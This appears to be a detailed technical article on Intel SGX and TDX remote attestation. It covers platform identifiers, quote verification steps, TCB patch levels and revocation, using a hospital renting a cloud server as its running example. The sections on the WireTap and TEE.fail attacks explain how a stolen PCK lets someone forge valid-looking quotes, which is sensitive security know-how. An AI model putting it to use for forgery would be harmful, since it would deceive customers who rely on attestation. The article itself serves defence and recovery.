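When the hospital later asks for a quote, its server gets the certificate from the cache. Intel receives one large batch from one computer, perhaps in another city, and doesn't see when or how often the hospital checks its server.

Some security updates require the owner to register the server with Intel again. If new microcode has a higher security version, the processors generate an additional platform key and a new manifest. The owner has to submit the manifest before Intel can certify the server at the new level. Until then, a request for all of the server's certificates returns "Not available" for that level. Intel says such updates happen at most twice a year. An update that affects only the TDX Module doesn't require registration.

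### When the identifiers change

Repairs and resets affect the PPID and PIID, which belong to the platform instance, differently from the PRIDs, which belong to the processors.

**Replacing a processor.** Suppose B fails and the cloud company replaces it with C. The BIOS finds that C has no valid key blob, turns SGX off and creates an *add request* identifying C. The company sends this to Intel with a subscription key, which is mandatory for this request. The Registration Service checks that Intel has certified C and hasn't revoked it, and that C is consistent with the existing platform. It then returns a signed *platform membership certificate*. After another restart, A checks that certificate and a signature from C, then shares the existing platform keys with C.

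The server keeps its platform keys and remains the same instance, so its PPID and PIID don't change. They also stay the same when the company adds a processor to an empty socket. When C replaces B, the server has C's PRID instead of B's. The company could later replace A in the same way, leaving the server with the same PPID but neither of its original processors.

The owner can also turn this procedure off in the BIOS. The server then treats the installation of C as a new first boot and generates new platform keys. This may suit operators whose servers have no internet connection, since adding a processor normally requires a response from Intel before SGX can start again. The setting therefore determines whether the server keeps its identity after the repair.

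The owner can choose **SGX Factory Reset** in the BIOS settings. It deletes all the key blobs, so the processors generate new random keys and a new manifest at the next start. Intel describes this as creating a new platform instance, so the server gets a new PIID.

A reset should also change the PPID, although Intel's guide doesn't say so directly. Intel explains that the PPID comes from the platform keys, and a reset replaces those keys with random new ones. This also fits Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4*, which ties the PPID of such a server to the platform instance.

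The PRIDs stay the same, because processors A and B haven't changed. Intel could use them to link the two instances if it kept the PRIDs from the earlier manifest. The hospital couldn't, because the PCK certificate has no field for a PRID. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, writes in the post *Platform Ownership Endorsements* that Intel's tool for ownership statements reads PRIDs from platform manifests and can read PIIDs from manifests, PCK certificates and quotes.

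A reset may also be reversible. Intel lets owners back up their key blobs and restore them if someone erases the flash or resets SGX. The owner has to enable access to the blobs in the BIOS beforehand and turn SGX off before writing them back. Restoring the old blobs brings back the old platform keys, and presumably the old PPID and PIID. An owner with two sets of backups might be able to switch one server between two identities. The blobs wouldn't work on other processors, because each processor encrypts its own blobs with its hardware key.

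**Moving a processor.** Suppose the company moves B from the working server to another one. Johnson and colleagues require that a processor stop using its old platform's keys after such a move. The old server's key blobs stay behind in its flash memory. If the new server admits B through the add procedure, B receives the new server's platform keys and works under that server's PPID and PIID. B keeps its own PRID. A keeps the old server's identifiers, because removing a processor doesn't change the platform keys.

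Swapping A and B between the sockets of one server changes nothing either. If the company moves both processors to another chassis without their key blobs, they start a new instance there. Copying the blobs too might preserve the old identity, but it may not work on different hardware because the blobs also contain configuration details that must stay the same.

| Event | PRID | PIID | PPID |
|---|---|---|---|
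| Security update | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Processor replaced through the add procedure | Replacement has its own | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| SGX Factory Reset | Unchanged | New | New |
| One processor moved elsewhere | Moves with the processor | Stays with the old server | Stays with the old server |

On a Xeon E server, the PPID belongs to the processor, so it should move with the chip.

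### What Intel knows about the owner

Intel's manufacturing records let it recognise each processor by its PRID. Through registration, Intel also learns the server's security version and that processors A and B belong to the same platform. If the owner registers the server directly, Intel also has the platform keys and can work out the PPID.

None of this identifies the cloud company. Like a certificate request, a direct registration request has no field for an owner or an address. The sender doesn't need an Intel account, and the service checks that the processors are genuine, but not who bought them.

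Even if a request includes a subscription key, the account holder may not be the company that runs the server, because a manufacturer or contractor could register machines before delivering them. Intel's service also receives each request's IP address, but in an offline registration this is the address of the computer that sent the files. The API documentation describes a random number for each request, which Intel uses for troubleshooting, but no other logs.

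Even a correct name can become outdated. If the cloud company sells the server without resetting it, the new owner gets a machine with the same PPID and valid certificates, and nothing notifies Intel of the sale. Intel says creating a new instance is useful when a company recycles a server, but leaves the decision to the owner. Intel also has no registration for a server whose owner never uses remote attestation. An investigator with full access to Intel's registration records could establish that two particular processors had formed a platform, but might not find out who was using it or in which country.

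Intel suggests that the cloud company's staff name each manifest file after the host it came from, so that they can identify the machine later. Someone with those files and the company's inventory could match a PIID and both processors' PRIDs to a particular machine in a particular building.

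## Checking one TDX quote from signature to verdict

The hospital has none of the cloud company's files, so it must decide whether to release the patient records based only on the quote from its server. Anyone can check a TDX quote on any computer. Intel lists several options: its own Trust Authority, a cloud company's service such as Microsoft Azure Attestation, the open-source verifier Trustee, or a service built on Intel's verification library. Intel (2023) documents what that library checks, and any other verifier has to make much the same checks.

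### The quote and its collateral

Apart from a few short type and length fields, a TDX quote in Intel's version 4 format has these parts, in this order:

| Part | Size in bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Header | 48 | Gives the format, the kind of key and the kind of environment |
| Body | 584 | Contains the measurements, attributes, TDX version numbers and the 64 free bytes |
| Quote signature | 64 | Covers the header and body |
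| Attestation public key | 64 | Checks the quote signature |
| Quoting enclave's report | 384 | Identifies the quoting enclave and ties the attestation key to it |
| PCK signature | 64 | Covers the quoting enclave's report |
| Authentication data | Varies | Holds anything the quoting enclave wants to add |
| PCK certificate chain | Varies | Leads from the PCK to Intel's root |

The quote can't show whether Intel has since revoked a certificate or found a flaw in the firmware. For that the hospital needs *collateral*, the other Intel-signed data that go into a check:

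- the root CA's revocation list, which covers the authorities directly below the root;
- the Platform CA's revocation list, which covers PCK certificates;
- the TDX version of TCB Info for the server's FMSPC;
- the published identity of Intel's TDX quoting enclave.

The hospital can take all of this from the cloud company's cache without trusting the company, because Intel signs every item. A dishonest company could still supply a table from before Intel announced a flaw, so each item has a date by which Intel expects to issue the next one. In Intel's samples, TCB Info and the enclave identities last 30 days, so an old copy can mislead a verifier with an accurate clock for about a month. Revocation lists can last longer, and the sample root list in Intel's setup guide runs from April 2023 to April 2024.

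The hospital should get Intel's root certificate separately and in advance. The quote includes a copy, but a forger could create a root certificate and include that instead.

### Following the signatures

The first six checks establish who signed what:

1. Verify the PCK certificate chain. The Platform CA's certificate must have a valid signature from Intel's root key, and the PCK certificate must have one from the Platform CA. This catches a certificate that somebody made up. The hospital also verifies the signatures on the collateral, so the cloud company can't substitute a more lenient patch table.
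2. Look for the certificates on the revocation lists. This catches a certificate that Intel issued and later withdrew, for instance because someone stole the key. The sample root list from 2023 is empty, so at that time Intel hadn't withdrawn any of the authorities below its root.
3. Check the PCK's signature over the quoting enclave's report. This catches a report that came from a different machine, or one that somebody has edited.
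4. Check that the report contains the hash of the attestation key. The report has 64 free bytes of its own. The first 32 must equal SHA256(attestation public key ‖ authentication data), and the rest must be zero. Without this check, an attacker could copy a genuine report and its PCK signature from an old quote and attach a different attestation key.
5. Compare the quoting enclave with its published identity. This catches a quoting enclave that Intel didn't write.
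6. Check the attestation key's signature over the quote's header and body, 632 bytes in all. This catches any change to the measurements after the quoting enclave signed them.

The fifth check is necessary because other companies can also write quoting enclaves. A PCK signature shows that an enclave ran on a particular machine, but that machine could also run an enclave written to sign false statements. The hospital therefore compares four parts of the enclave's report with the identity Intel publishes: a hash of the key that signed the enclave, the product number (2 for the TDX quoting enclave) and two groups of settings.

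Some settings may vary, so Intel supplies a mask that shows which bits count. In Intel's sample identity, the first byte of the attributes is 11 in hexadecimal and the first byte of the mask is FB. The verifier ANDs the enclave's byte with the mask and compares the result with 11. An enclave whose byte is 15 passes, because 15 AND FB = 11. If the cloud company had loaded the same enclave in debug mode, which lets the host look inside it, the byte would be 17 and the check would fail, because 17 AND FB = 13.

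Intel's library reports most of these failures as errors:

| What went wrong | What the library returns |
|---|---|
| The PCK certificate chain doesn't verify | SGX_QL_PCK_CERT_CHAIN_ERROR |
| The PCK signature doesn't fit the enclave's report | SGX_QL_QE_REPORT_INVALID_SIGNATURE |
| The attestation key doesn't fit the hash | SGX_QL_QE_REPORT_ATT_KEY_MISMATCH |
| The quoting enclave doesn't fit its identity | SGX_QL_QEIDENTITY_MISMATCH |
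| The patch table is for another type of machine | SGX_QL_TCBINFO_MISMATCH |
| The patch table is too old to include the server's TDX Module | SGX_QL_TDX_MODULE_MISMATCH |

If all six checks pass, the hospital knows that Intel's quoting enclave signed this quote on a genuine Intel machine. The machine's firmware could still have a flaw that lets the operator read everything inside.

### Comparing patch levels

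To find out how well patched the server is, the verifier reads the FMSPC from the PCK certificate and gets the matching TCB Info, a table of *TCB levels* with the best one first. In the TDX version, each level sets minimum versions for 16 SGX components, the PCE and 16 TDX components.

Call the component versions in the PCK certificate s₁ to s₁₆, the PCE version in the certificate p, and the TDX versions in the quote's body t₁ to t₁₆. A level with the minimums S, P and T matches the server if

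sᵢ ≥ Sᵢ for every i, p ≥ P, and tᵢ ≥ Tᵢ for every i.

The verifier goes down the list and stops at the first level that matches. Intel's sample table for the Sapphire Rapids code 50806F000000 has two levels. Suppose the cloud company hasn't yet updated the PCE on the hospital's server:

| | Hospital's server | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX components 1 to 8 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 2 |
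| SGX components 9 to 16 | All 0 | All 0 | All 0 |
| PCE | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| TDX components 1 to 3 | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
| TDX components 4 to 16 | All 0 | All 0 | All 0 |
| Date of the level | | November 10, 2021 | January 4, 2018 |
| Status | | UpToDate | OutOfDate |

The server meets the component minimums of the first level, but its PCE version is 5 and the level requires 11. The verifier moves on to the second level, where the server meets every minimum, and reads the status OutOfDate. Once the company installs the new PCE and fetches the new PCK certificate, the server will match the first level.

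A high version number doesn't make up for a low one elsewhere. If the first component, the early microcode, had version 0 instead of 1, the server would fail both levels even with the newest PCE. Intel treats a server that matches no level as unsupported.

The operator can't improve the result by attaching a certificate for a higher level, because the PCE derives the PCK for the level the certificate describes and can do this only for the server's actual level or a lower one. But an operator who patches a server and leaves the old certificate in the cache will make the server appear to be at a lower level than it is.

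Newer TDX Modules need one more lookup. If the second TDX number in the quote isn't 0, it is the version of the TDX Module. The verifier then leaves the first two TDX numbers out of the main comparison and finds the entry for that version in a separate list. For example, if the quote's TDX numbers begin with 4 and 1, the verifier finds the entry for version 1 and compares 4 with the security versions listed there. If the entry lists 5 as up to date and 3 as outdated, the module is outdated.

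The quoting enclave also has a security version and a status, so a check can produce up to three statuses, one each for the platform, the TDX Module and the quoting enclave. A cautious verifier uses the worst of them.

### What each result means

Intel's library can return 11 results. Seven correspond to the statuses in TCB Info, with "OK" instead of "UpToDate". The responses in the last column suit a hospital that would accept losing a day's work to protect patient records.

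| Result | Condition of the server | Cautious response |
|---|---|---|
| OK | It has every patch that Intel currently requires | Accept, if the collateral is current |
| Software hardening needed | It has the patches, but software in the trust domain has to guard against some flaws itself | Accept only a build known to include those defences |
| Configuration needed | It has the patches, but a hardware setting may leave it exposed | Refuse until the operator changes the setting |
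| Configuration and software hardening needed | It has both of these problems | Refuse until the operator changes the setting, then check the build |
| Out of date | It lacks required patches | Refuse, or allow a short grace period |
| Out of date, configuration needed | It lacks patches and has an unsafe setting | Refuse |
| Relaunch advised | It has the patches, but the trust domain started under older TDX software | Restart the trust domain and consider replacing its secrets |
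| Relaunch advised, configuration needed | The trust domain needs a restart and the server has an unsafe setting | Refuse until the operator changes the setting, then restart |
| Invalid signature | The signature over the quote is wrong | Refuse |
| Revoked | Intel has revoked the attestation key or the platform | Refuse |
| Unspecified | An error stopped the check | Refuse |

The two relaunch results occur because an operator can update the TDX software while trust domains keep running. The hospital's virtual machine then runs on patched software, but a flaw in the old version could have exposed whatever it held before the update. Intel lets the customer decide whether that possible exposure matters.

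Intel calls the first eight results "non-terminal", meaning that a verifier may apply its own policy to them. No policy should rescue the last three. For a verifier that wants to follow Intel's policy strictly, Intel sets three conditions:

- the function that checks the quote returns its success code;
- none of the collateral has expired;
- the result is OK.

The library returns a status code and a separate verification result, and a careless programmer could easily check only one of them. A success code means only that the library managed to evaluate the quote, so the result can still be bad. If the collateral has expired, the library reports this in another output and continues without returning an error. It checks expiry against a date the caller supplies, so a program that passes last year's date could miss collateral that has expired since then.

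Intel describes ways to relax the rule for customers who can't always require OK. A verifier can allow a grace period by comparing the date of the matching TCB level with a limit. The old level in the sample table dates from January 2018, so a hospital that tolerated levels up to a year old would have refused the server in April 2022, when Intel issued the table.

To check whether a server has the patch for a particular flaw, a verifier can compare the date Intel announced the flaw with the date of the server's TCB level. If the level's date is the same or later, the server has the patch. A verifier without a reliable clock can record the serial numbers on Intel's revocation lists and TCB tables, and refuse any collateral with a number lower than the latest it has recorded.

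### How an SGX quote differs

Intel (2025) describes the same chain of signatures for SGX. An SGX quote covers a single enclave, so it contains a 384-byte enclave report instead of the 584-byte TDX body. A code in the header shows which kind of quote it is.

Intel has a separate quoting enclave for SGX, with a different signing key and product number 1. Its sample identity lists security version 6 as up to date and versions 5, 4, 2 and 1 as outdated. The verifier uses the highest listed version that isn't above the enclave's own, so an enclave with version 3 would match the entry for 2 and be outdated.

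The patch comparison is shorter for an SGX quote. It uses the SGX version of TCB Info, which has no TDX numbers, and ends with the PCE version. The two relaunch results don't apply. The customer then compares two main values with the expected ones: MRENCLAVE, a hash of the enclave's initial contents, and MRSIGNER, a hash of the key that signed the enclave.

### The checks left to the hospital

A result of OK means that a real trust domain produced the quote on a patched machine. Intel's library doesn't check the rest of the quote's body, so a trust domain running the cloud company's spying software instead of the hospital's software could get the same result. Intel leaves several checks to the customer.

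The hospital should first check that the quote is fresh by looking in the quote's 64 free bytes for the *nonce*, the random number it sent with its request. The trust domain can also tie the quote to the encrypted connection by filling these bytes with a hash of both the nonce and the connection's public key.

The hospital then compares MRTD and the four RTMR registers with values it calculated in advance or got from a supplier. Different suppliers produce different values for the same register, so the hospital must know whose firmware and operating system it is running. Intel refers customers to the firmware supplier for the first two RTMR values, the operating system supplier for the third and the workload owner for the fourth.

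The debug flag is one bit in the body's attributes. When it is 1, the host can read the trust domain's memory and processor state, so the protection is effectively off, but the trust domain still gets a properly signed quote. Intel reserves the other seven bits in that byte for future debugging functions and advises customers not to trust a quote in which any of the eight is set. Another bit, SEPT_VE_DISABLE, affects how the trust domain handles certain memory faults, and Intel says this setting matters for Linux security.

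The body also has a field called MROWNER, for an identifier of the trust domain's owner rather than the server's. Whoever creates the virtual machine chooses the value, so it might identify the hospital, but it contains no information from Intel or the server about who owns the hardware.

The hospital also has to trust the computer that does the checking. If it runs the library on a rented machine, someone who controls that machine could change "Out of date" to "OK". Intel offers a *quote verification enclave* for this case. The enclave performs the check in protected memory and puts the following hash in a report of its own:

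SHA256(nonce ‖ quote ‖ date of the check ‖ expiry status ‖ result ‖ supplemental data)

The hospital's own enclave on the same machine can check that report and confirm that nobody changed the result. If the hospital runs the library on its own trusted computer, it doesn't need this check, and the computer doesn't need to support SGX.

### How Intel raises the required level

A server that passes today may fail next month even if nothing on it changes. When Intel learns of a flaw in the microcode, the TDX Module or another part of the TCB, it publishes a fix and usually raises the level a server must reach to count as up to date. Intel calls this *TCB recovery* and aims to do it twice a year.

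If Intel announces a microcode flaw, the cloud company has to install new firmware, restart its servers and register them again. It then fetches new PCK certificates and caches them. Verifiers also have to fetch new collateral, because a verifier with the old table would still classify an unpatched server as up to date.

Intel publishes two versions of the collateral so that operators have time to do this. The *early* version usually changes on the day Intel announces the flaw, and the *standard* version usually changes 12 months later. For most of that year, two hospitals could check the same quote on the same day and get different results. The unpatched server would be out of date from March 1 under the early table, but could remain up to date until the following March under the standard table.

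Intel's service sends the standard version by default. A hospital that overlooks this setting could accept servers with a flaw that has been public for months. If it requests the early version, it may have to reject servers that the cloud company hasn't had time to patch. A sensible compromise would be for the hospital to use the early version but set its own grace period, perhaps 60 days instead of a year.

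Each round of changes also has a TCB evaluation data number, shared by the patch tables of all processor types and the enclave identities. If the standard version is at 17 and the early version is at 19, a verifier can also ask for 18, but Intel's service no longer supplies 16. A contract could use this number to specify the exact set of patches a cloud company must have installed by a certain date.

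Some fixes don't affect the result, because Intel can enforce a fix only if attestation can detect whether the server has it. Intel also accepts that a customer may decide to trust an outdated server if it lacks only fixes for minor problems.

### What formal analysis has proved

All of these checks assume that the protocol itself is sound. When Intel introduced DCAP, nobody had published a formal proof of its soundness. In *Formal Foundations for Intel SGX Data Center Attestation Primitives* (2020), Sardar, Faqeh and Fetzer modeled the SGX version of the protocol mathematically and used automated software to check whether it met its security goals. They found that it keeps secrets confidential and protects the integrity of data against a *Dolev–Yao adversary*, a standard hypothetical attacker who controls the whole network and can read, block, change or invent any message, but can't break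 the cryptography.

The proof assumes that there are no side-channel attacks and that the enclaves contain no vulnerabilities. Under these assumptions, it shows that an attacker can't defeat the protocol by rearranging its messages. It doesn't cover attackers who extract a key from the hardware, because the model assumes that this can't happen. It also applies only to verification without Intel's quote verification enclave.

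The 2020 proof doesn't cover TDX, which has extra steps. In slides for a conference talk, Sardar (2024) says this line of research addresses the problem of "ad-hoc and unverified designs", and lists separate work on TDX. On *formal spec TEE*, the web page for one of these projects, Sardar, Fossati and colleagues describe a model of TDX attestation that they built with ProVerif, a tool for analysing security protocols, and published in *IEEE Access* in 2024.

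Researchers have to know exactly what a protocol does before they can prove anything about it, and flaws in the documentation made this harder. Sardar and colleagues report many inconsistencies in the existing literature on DCAP and present a few. On the later project's page, which the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the researchers complain of incomplete, vague and outdated specifications. One of their examples is the second number in the list of TDX components.

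Intel's documents conflict on which TDX numbers to compare. According to Intel's 2023 library guide, the library compares all 16 TDX numbers in the quote with the 16 in TCB Info. Intel's certificate service documentation tells verifiers to leave out the first two if the second isn't 0. A programmer who followed only the library guide could judge a newer TDX Module by the wrong numbers.

The library guide also has a mistake in its glossary, which describes the quoting enclave's report as containing a hash of the *private* attestation key. The guide's description of the procedure correctly refers to the public key. The hospital couldn't perform the fourth check with a hash of the private key, because it never sees that key.

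### What the result reveals about the machine

By default, the hospital gets three things from Intel's library: a success or error code, the expiry status of the collateral, and one of the 11 results. None of them identifies the server. Two equally well patched machines in Frankfurt and Singapore would produce identical results, so a year of daily "OK" results would not show whether the hospital had dealt with one server or many.

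The library can identify the server if the caller asks. The function that checks quotes has an optional output, the *supplemental data*, which includes these fields:

| Field | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| pck_ppid | 16 bytes | The PPID |
| platform_instance_id | 16 bytes | The PIID |
| tcb_level_date_tag | A date | The date of the matching TCB level |
| sa_list | Text | Intel's security advisories, by number |

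To get the supplemental data, the caller asks how much space they need, allocates that much memory and passes its address to the function. If the caller passes a null pointer instead, the library returns no supplemental data. Intel notes beside the PPID field that it "can be used for platform ownership checks". The library doesn't make these checks itself and has no list of owners to compare the PPID with.

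Intel's guide defines the PIID as valid only if the server's SGX type is 1, and as undefined otherwise. But the guide doesn't cover the newer type 2, so a program that followed it exactly would discard a type 2 server's PIID. It would be safer to check whether the certificate contains a PIID.

If the hospital pays another company to check its quotes and receives only a pass or fail, that company can see which server each quote came from, but the hospital can't tell from the result. To find out, the hospital could keep the quotes and read the PPID from the certificates itself.

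Like the certificate, a quote's header can link it to other quotes. Intel's software puts a 16-byte platform identifier in the header, apparently the QE_ID that operators use to find certificates in their caches. This identifier is the same in every quote that one quoting enclave produces on one machine, so two quotes that share it probably come from the same server, even if someone has removed the certificates.

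Intel suggests that a quoting enclave could use the authentication data to record the customer, geography or network, and the PCK signature would cover whatever the enclave wrote there. But Intel's library accepts only quotes from Intel's own quoting enclave. A cloud company that wanted to include a location would have to write its own enclave and persuade customers to use a different verifier, and those customers would have only the company's word that the location was true.

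## When a server's signing key is stolen

All of the hospital's checks assume that only Intel's enclaves can use a server's signing keys. In October 2025 two research projects recovered such keys from servers that the researchers could physically open. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap obtained the attestation key of a third-generation Xeon Scalable server. *Poster*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that TEE.fail obtained the PCK of a fifth-generation one. Both teams spent less than $1,000 on equipment, and both servers had a fully trusted patch status. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6 as affected by the TEE.fail attack. Those were all the TDX server generations on sale at the time.

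### What each key allows

A thief who has only the attestation key can sign any measurements, but has to attach the quoting enclave's report and PCK signature that the server originally produced for that key. A key from the SGX quoting enclave therefore can't produce a convincing TDX quote, because the verifier would find product number 1 in the report instead of 2. The report also fixes the quoting enclave's version, so the forgeries become outdated when Intel retires that version.

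A stolen PCK is more useful to a thief than a stolen attestation key because the PCK certifies attestation keys. Chuang and colleagues used a stolen PCK to certify their own attestation keys, which had never been inside an Intel quoting enclave. They could then sign both SGX and TDX quotes. If a verifier blocked one of these attestation keys, the thief could make another.

| Part of the quote | Thief with the attestation key | Thief with the PCK |
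|---|---|---|
| Measurements, attributes and free bytes | Can change | Can change |
| TDX version numbers | Can change | Can change |
| Platform identifier in the header | Can change | Can change |
| Attestation key | Has only the stolen one | Can make new ones |
| Quoting enclave's identity and version | Can't change | Can change |
| PPID, PIID, FMSPC and patch level in the PCK certificate | Can't change | Can't change |

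Neither thief can change the last row, because Intel signed the certificate. The identifier in the header is less reliable than the PPID or PIID, because only the attestation key protects it.

### What the hospital would see

Suppose a thief has the PCK of one of the cloud company's servers and answers the hospital's request from an ordinary computer at home. The quote contains the hospital's nonce, the measurements it expects and a debug flag of 0. Every signature is valid, and Intel's library returns OK. If the hospital asks for the supplemental data, it gets the PPID of the server whose key was stolen, which is still in the company's data centre. The hospital would release the patient records to an unprotected machine.

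Chuang and colleagues tested this on systems already in use. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, uses TDX so that its operators can't exploit what they see. With a forged quote, a dishonest operator could obtain BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of users undetected. The researchers also ran programs outside any protected environment while passing the checks of dstack, a toolkit for running software in trust domains. They also presented the attestation of an Nvidia graphics processor in another computer as if it were their own. Because a PCK certificate doesn't cover accelerators, customers need a way to tie the certificate to the separate evidence about the accelerators.

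In most of these cases, the operator is the likely thief. SecurityWeek describes a similar example from WireTap, in which researchers used a stolen key to fake proofs that a member of the Crust storage network was storing data.

### One identity in two places

The thief can copy the robbed server's identity but can't make up a new PPID, because Intel wouldn't have signed a certificate for it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) bases a defence on this, in which the hospital accepts only servers on a list of vetted PPIDs. The thief would then need the key of a listed server, because quotes forged with a key from a server bought second-hand would carry that server's unlisted PPID.

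This defence doesn't protect against someone stealing a key before the server joins the list. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's support forum, Elod worries about second-hand processors whose keys someone stole months or years before installation. A list of owners' machines also can't stop an owner from stealing the key of a listed server. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes a way to check proprietary software without revealing it, recommends that a neutral third party host the attesting machine, because a developer who hosted it could forge certificates.

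An owner might collect several genuine identities from one server. An SGX Factory Reset apparently doesn't cancel the old certificate, so an owner who extracted the PCK before each reset could present one machine as several servers at the same time. Only Intel could detect this, and only if it kept the processors' PRIDs.

A register that collected quotes from many customers might notice one PPID in two places. Two simultaneous quotes with the same PPID prove nothing, because one server can host many virtual machines. The register would need other signs:

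- Quotes with the same PPID arrive from network addresses in different countries. This is suggestive, but traffic can pass through relays.
- The patch level keeps switching. If the cloud company installs new microcode while the thief still uses the old PCK, quotes with the same PPID will alternate between the two levels.
- Many attestation keys appear under one PPID. This is weaker evidence, because an honest server has separate keys for SGX and TDX and could generate new ones after a reinstallation.

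A careful thief could avoid detection through the register by using the copied key only while the real server is off. The register would also lack any forged quote that its recipient didn't pass on, and under DCAP, Intel usually wouldn't see that quote either.

### Intel's response

In a notice on memory encryption, Intel (2025) treats these attacks as outside what its products protect against and says it doesn't plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. The notice cites Intel's 2021 design paper by Johnson and colleagues. According to that paper, the encryption resists an attacker who sees the encrypted contents of memory once, but not one who can watch them change. It also doesn't protect against physical tampering or the replay of old data. Intel gave up those protections, which its earlier SGX processors had, to make much larger protected memories practical.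 Chuang and colleagues report an increase from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

Intel disclosed the limit in a note below a table in a technical paper. Many of the blockchain projects that Chuang and colleagues examined let anyone with a valid quote join, wherever the machine is. Those projects used the hardware so they wouldn't have to trust its operator, even though Intel was relying on the operator to guard it.

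Intel advises customers to understand how well a platform is physically protected. It suggests that owners show which platforms they control by identifying the platform certificates they hold. Having a copy of a certificate can't prove control, because every customer who receives a quote may get one. The owner has to make a claim about the certificate that others can check, and the customer still has to trust the owner's physical security and staff.

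Intel also recommends the cryptographic integrity mode of its memory encryption as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM, another 2025 project, in which researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham were able to read and write SGX-protected memory. The mode detects some changes to memory and is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. Intel does not present it as a defense against WireTap or TEE.fail. Those attacks read memory without altering it, so a check for alterations wouldn't be expected to stop them.

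The integrity mode doesn't stop all tampering either. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who controls a server and has had brief physical access to it can still give their own trust domain a false measurement. The attacker doesn't need a stolen key, because the server's real quoting enclave signs the false report. The PPID correctly identifies the machine, so a list of vetted PPIDs helps only if the people with physical access to those machines are honest.

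### Revoking the certificate

If Intel learns of a stolen PCK, it can add the key's certificate to the Platform CA's revocation list. The TEE.fail researchers built a bot that produced fake quotes with a genuine key. In November 2025, Intel's SGX and TDX services team announced that it had updated its revocation lists so that the bot's quotes would fail verification. Verifiers needed to download the Platform CA's list again after 2 p.m. Pacific time on November 9, 12 days after Intel's security announcement about TEE.fail.

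A revocation has no effect on a verifier that keeps using an old list. Intel's team warned that a sample verification tool supplied with the bot contained an old list and would continue to accept the fake quotes. Even a company that refreshes its cache within Intel's 30-day limit could accept fake quotes for almost a month after a revocation.

Revoking one certificate may not be enough, because a server can have one for each TCB level. To shut out a thief who had access to the PCE's secrets, Intel would have to revoke the certificates for the server's current level and all lower levels. Intel didn't specify in its November notice which certificates it revoked.

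Intel also has to find out about the theft. The researchers reported their theft, and Intel asks anyone who suspects misuse of a key to contact its product security team. Sakurai expects that going through the manufacturer may take time and argues that the owner should be able to withdraw its own endorsement of a server immediately. A hospital that used such endorsements could then refuse the server whose key was stolen before Intel acted.

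### Giving the server new keys

The honest server uses the same certificate as the thief, so revoking it blocks the server too. To restore the server, the cloud company can use SGX Factory Reset and register it again, which gives it a new PCK and PPID. A reset alone doesn't stop the thief, because Intel's certificate for the old key can remain valid for years, and forged quotes would continue to pass until Intel revoked it.

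A sensible recovery would therefore go in this order:

1. Remove the old PPID from any list of vetted servers and ask Intel to revoke its certificates.
2. Inspect the server for added hardware and move it somewhere the thief can't reach.
3. Reset the platform keys and register the new instance.
4. Add the new PPID to the list.

If the company reset the server before securing it, the thief could take the new key as well. The procedure also works only if Intel revokes just the PCK certificates. If Intel revoked the processors themselves, it would reject the new registration, and the company would have to replace the processors.

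It's unclear whether Intel would consider these steps sufficient. Elod asked which recovery procedures Intel supports, how long they take and whether an inspection followed by locking up the server would be enough. As of November 2025, nobody had replied.

A reset can also destroy data. Another user of Intel's forum, brenzi, hesitated to reset a server with a single Xeon Gold processor for fear of losing its enclaves' encrypted data. The person who replied confirmed that even this server used platform keys to encrypt the data. Restoring a backup of the old keys would presumably bring back the stolen PCK, so it would be safer for the company to have its enclaves move the data elsewhere before the reset.

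Sakurai suggests that organisations could also reset servers when first deploying them, which would deal with keys stolen from second-hand machines. A reset wouldn't work on a Xeon E server, whose PCK comes from a key in the processor's fuses, but neither project attacked that kind of machine.

### Why a software update isn't enough

Intel's usual remedy, a TCB recovery, doesn't work here. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change how current processors encrypt memory. Intel's table of TCB recoveries, of which the latest is number 21 from February 2026, has no entry for WireTap or TEE.fail. A verifier therefore can't require a patch level that prevents the theft.

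An update for some other flaw may still make a stolen key less useful. If the update raises the server's TCB level, the thief has only the old PCK, whose certificate Intel will eventually rate as out of date in its tables. For example, the August 2025 recovery required new microcode on fifth-generation servers, but Intel didn't enforce it in its default tables until August 12, 2026. For most of that year, a hospital using the default tables could have accepted quotes signed with a key from before the update.

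The February 2026 recovery did even less against forgeries, because it required only a new TDX Module, and a thief can put any module version in a forged quote. If the thief still has access to the server, no update prevents a second theft.

Intel now plans to phase out SGX after Xeon 7 in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) attributes the decision to the way cloud companies use the technology. Later processors will need a way to sign TDX quotes without SGX enclaves. But a Xeon 7 server that the hospital's cloud company buys in 2027 could have a PCK certificate valid until 2034.

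## Google's public record of its TDX servers

The hospital can use a list of vetted PPIDs that Google keeps for its own machines. This list, the *confidential host registry*, is a collection of small records that anyone can look up by PPID. If Google has a record for the PPID in a quote, that PPID belongs to a server that Google has listed as its own. Google's tutorial *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* gives the instructions (CVM stands for confidential virtual machine).

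### Looking up one host

Suppose the hospital's cloud company is Google, and the hospital rents the machine used in the tutorial, a small virtual machine of type c3-standard-4 in us-central1-c. Google divides its cloud into regions and each region into zones, so this is zone c of the region us-central1, in Iowa. The hospital would check it as follows:

1. It sends 64 random bytes, and the virtual machine returns a TDX quote that contains them.
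2. It verifies the quote with Google's open-source checking tool, which can also download Intel's collateral and revocation lists.
3. It compares MRTD, the measurement of the virtual firmware, with the values Google publishes for its own firmware.
4. It reads the PPID from the PCK certificate, as 32 hexadecimal digits.
5. It downloads the record for that PPID from Google's storage service.

The record in Google's example has only two fields:

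| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| zone | us-central1 | Where the host is |
| timestamp | 2026-02-17T11:25:12Z | When Google last provisioned and verified the host's attestation certificates |

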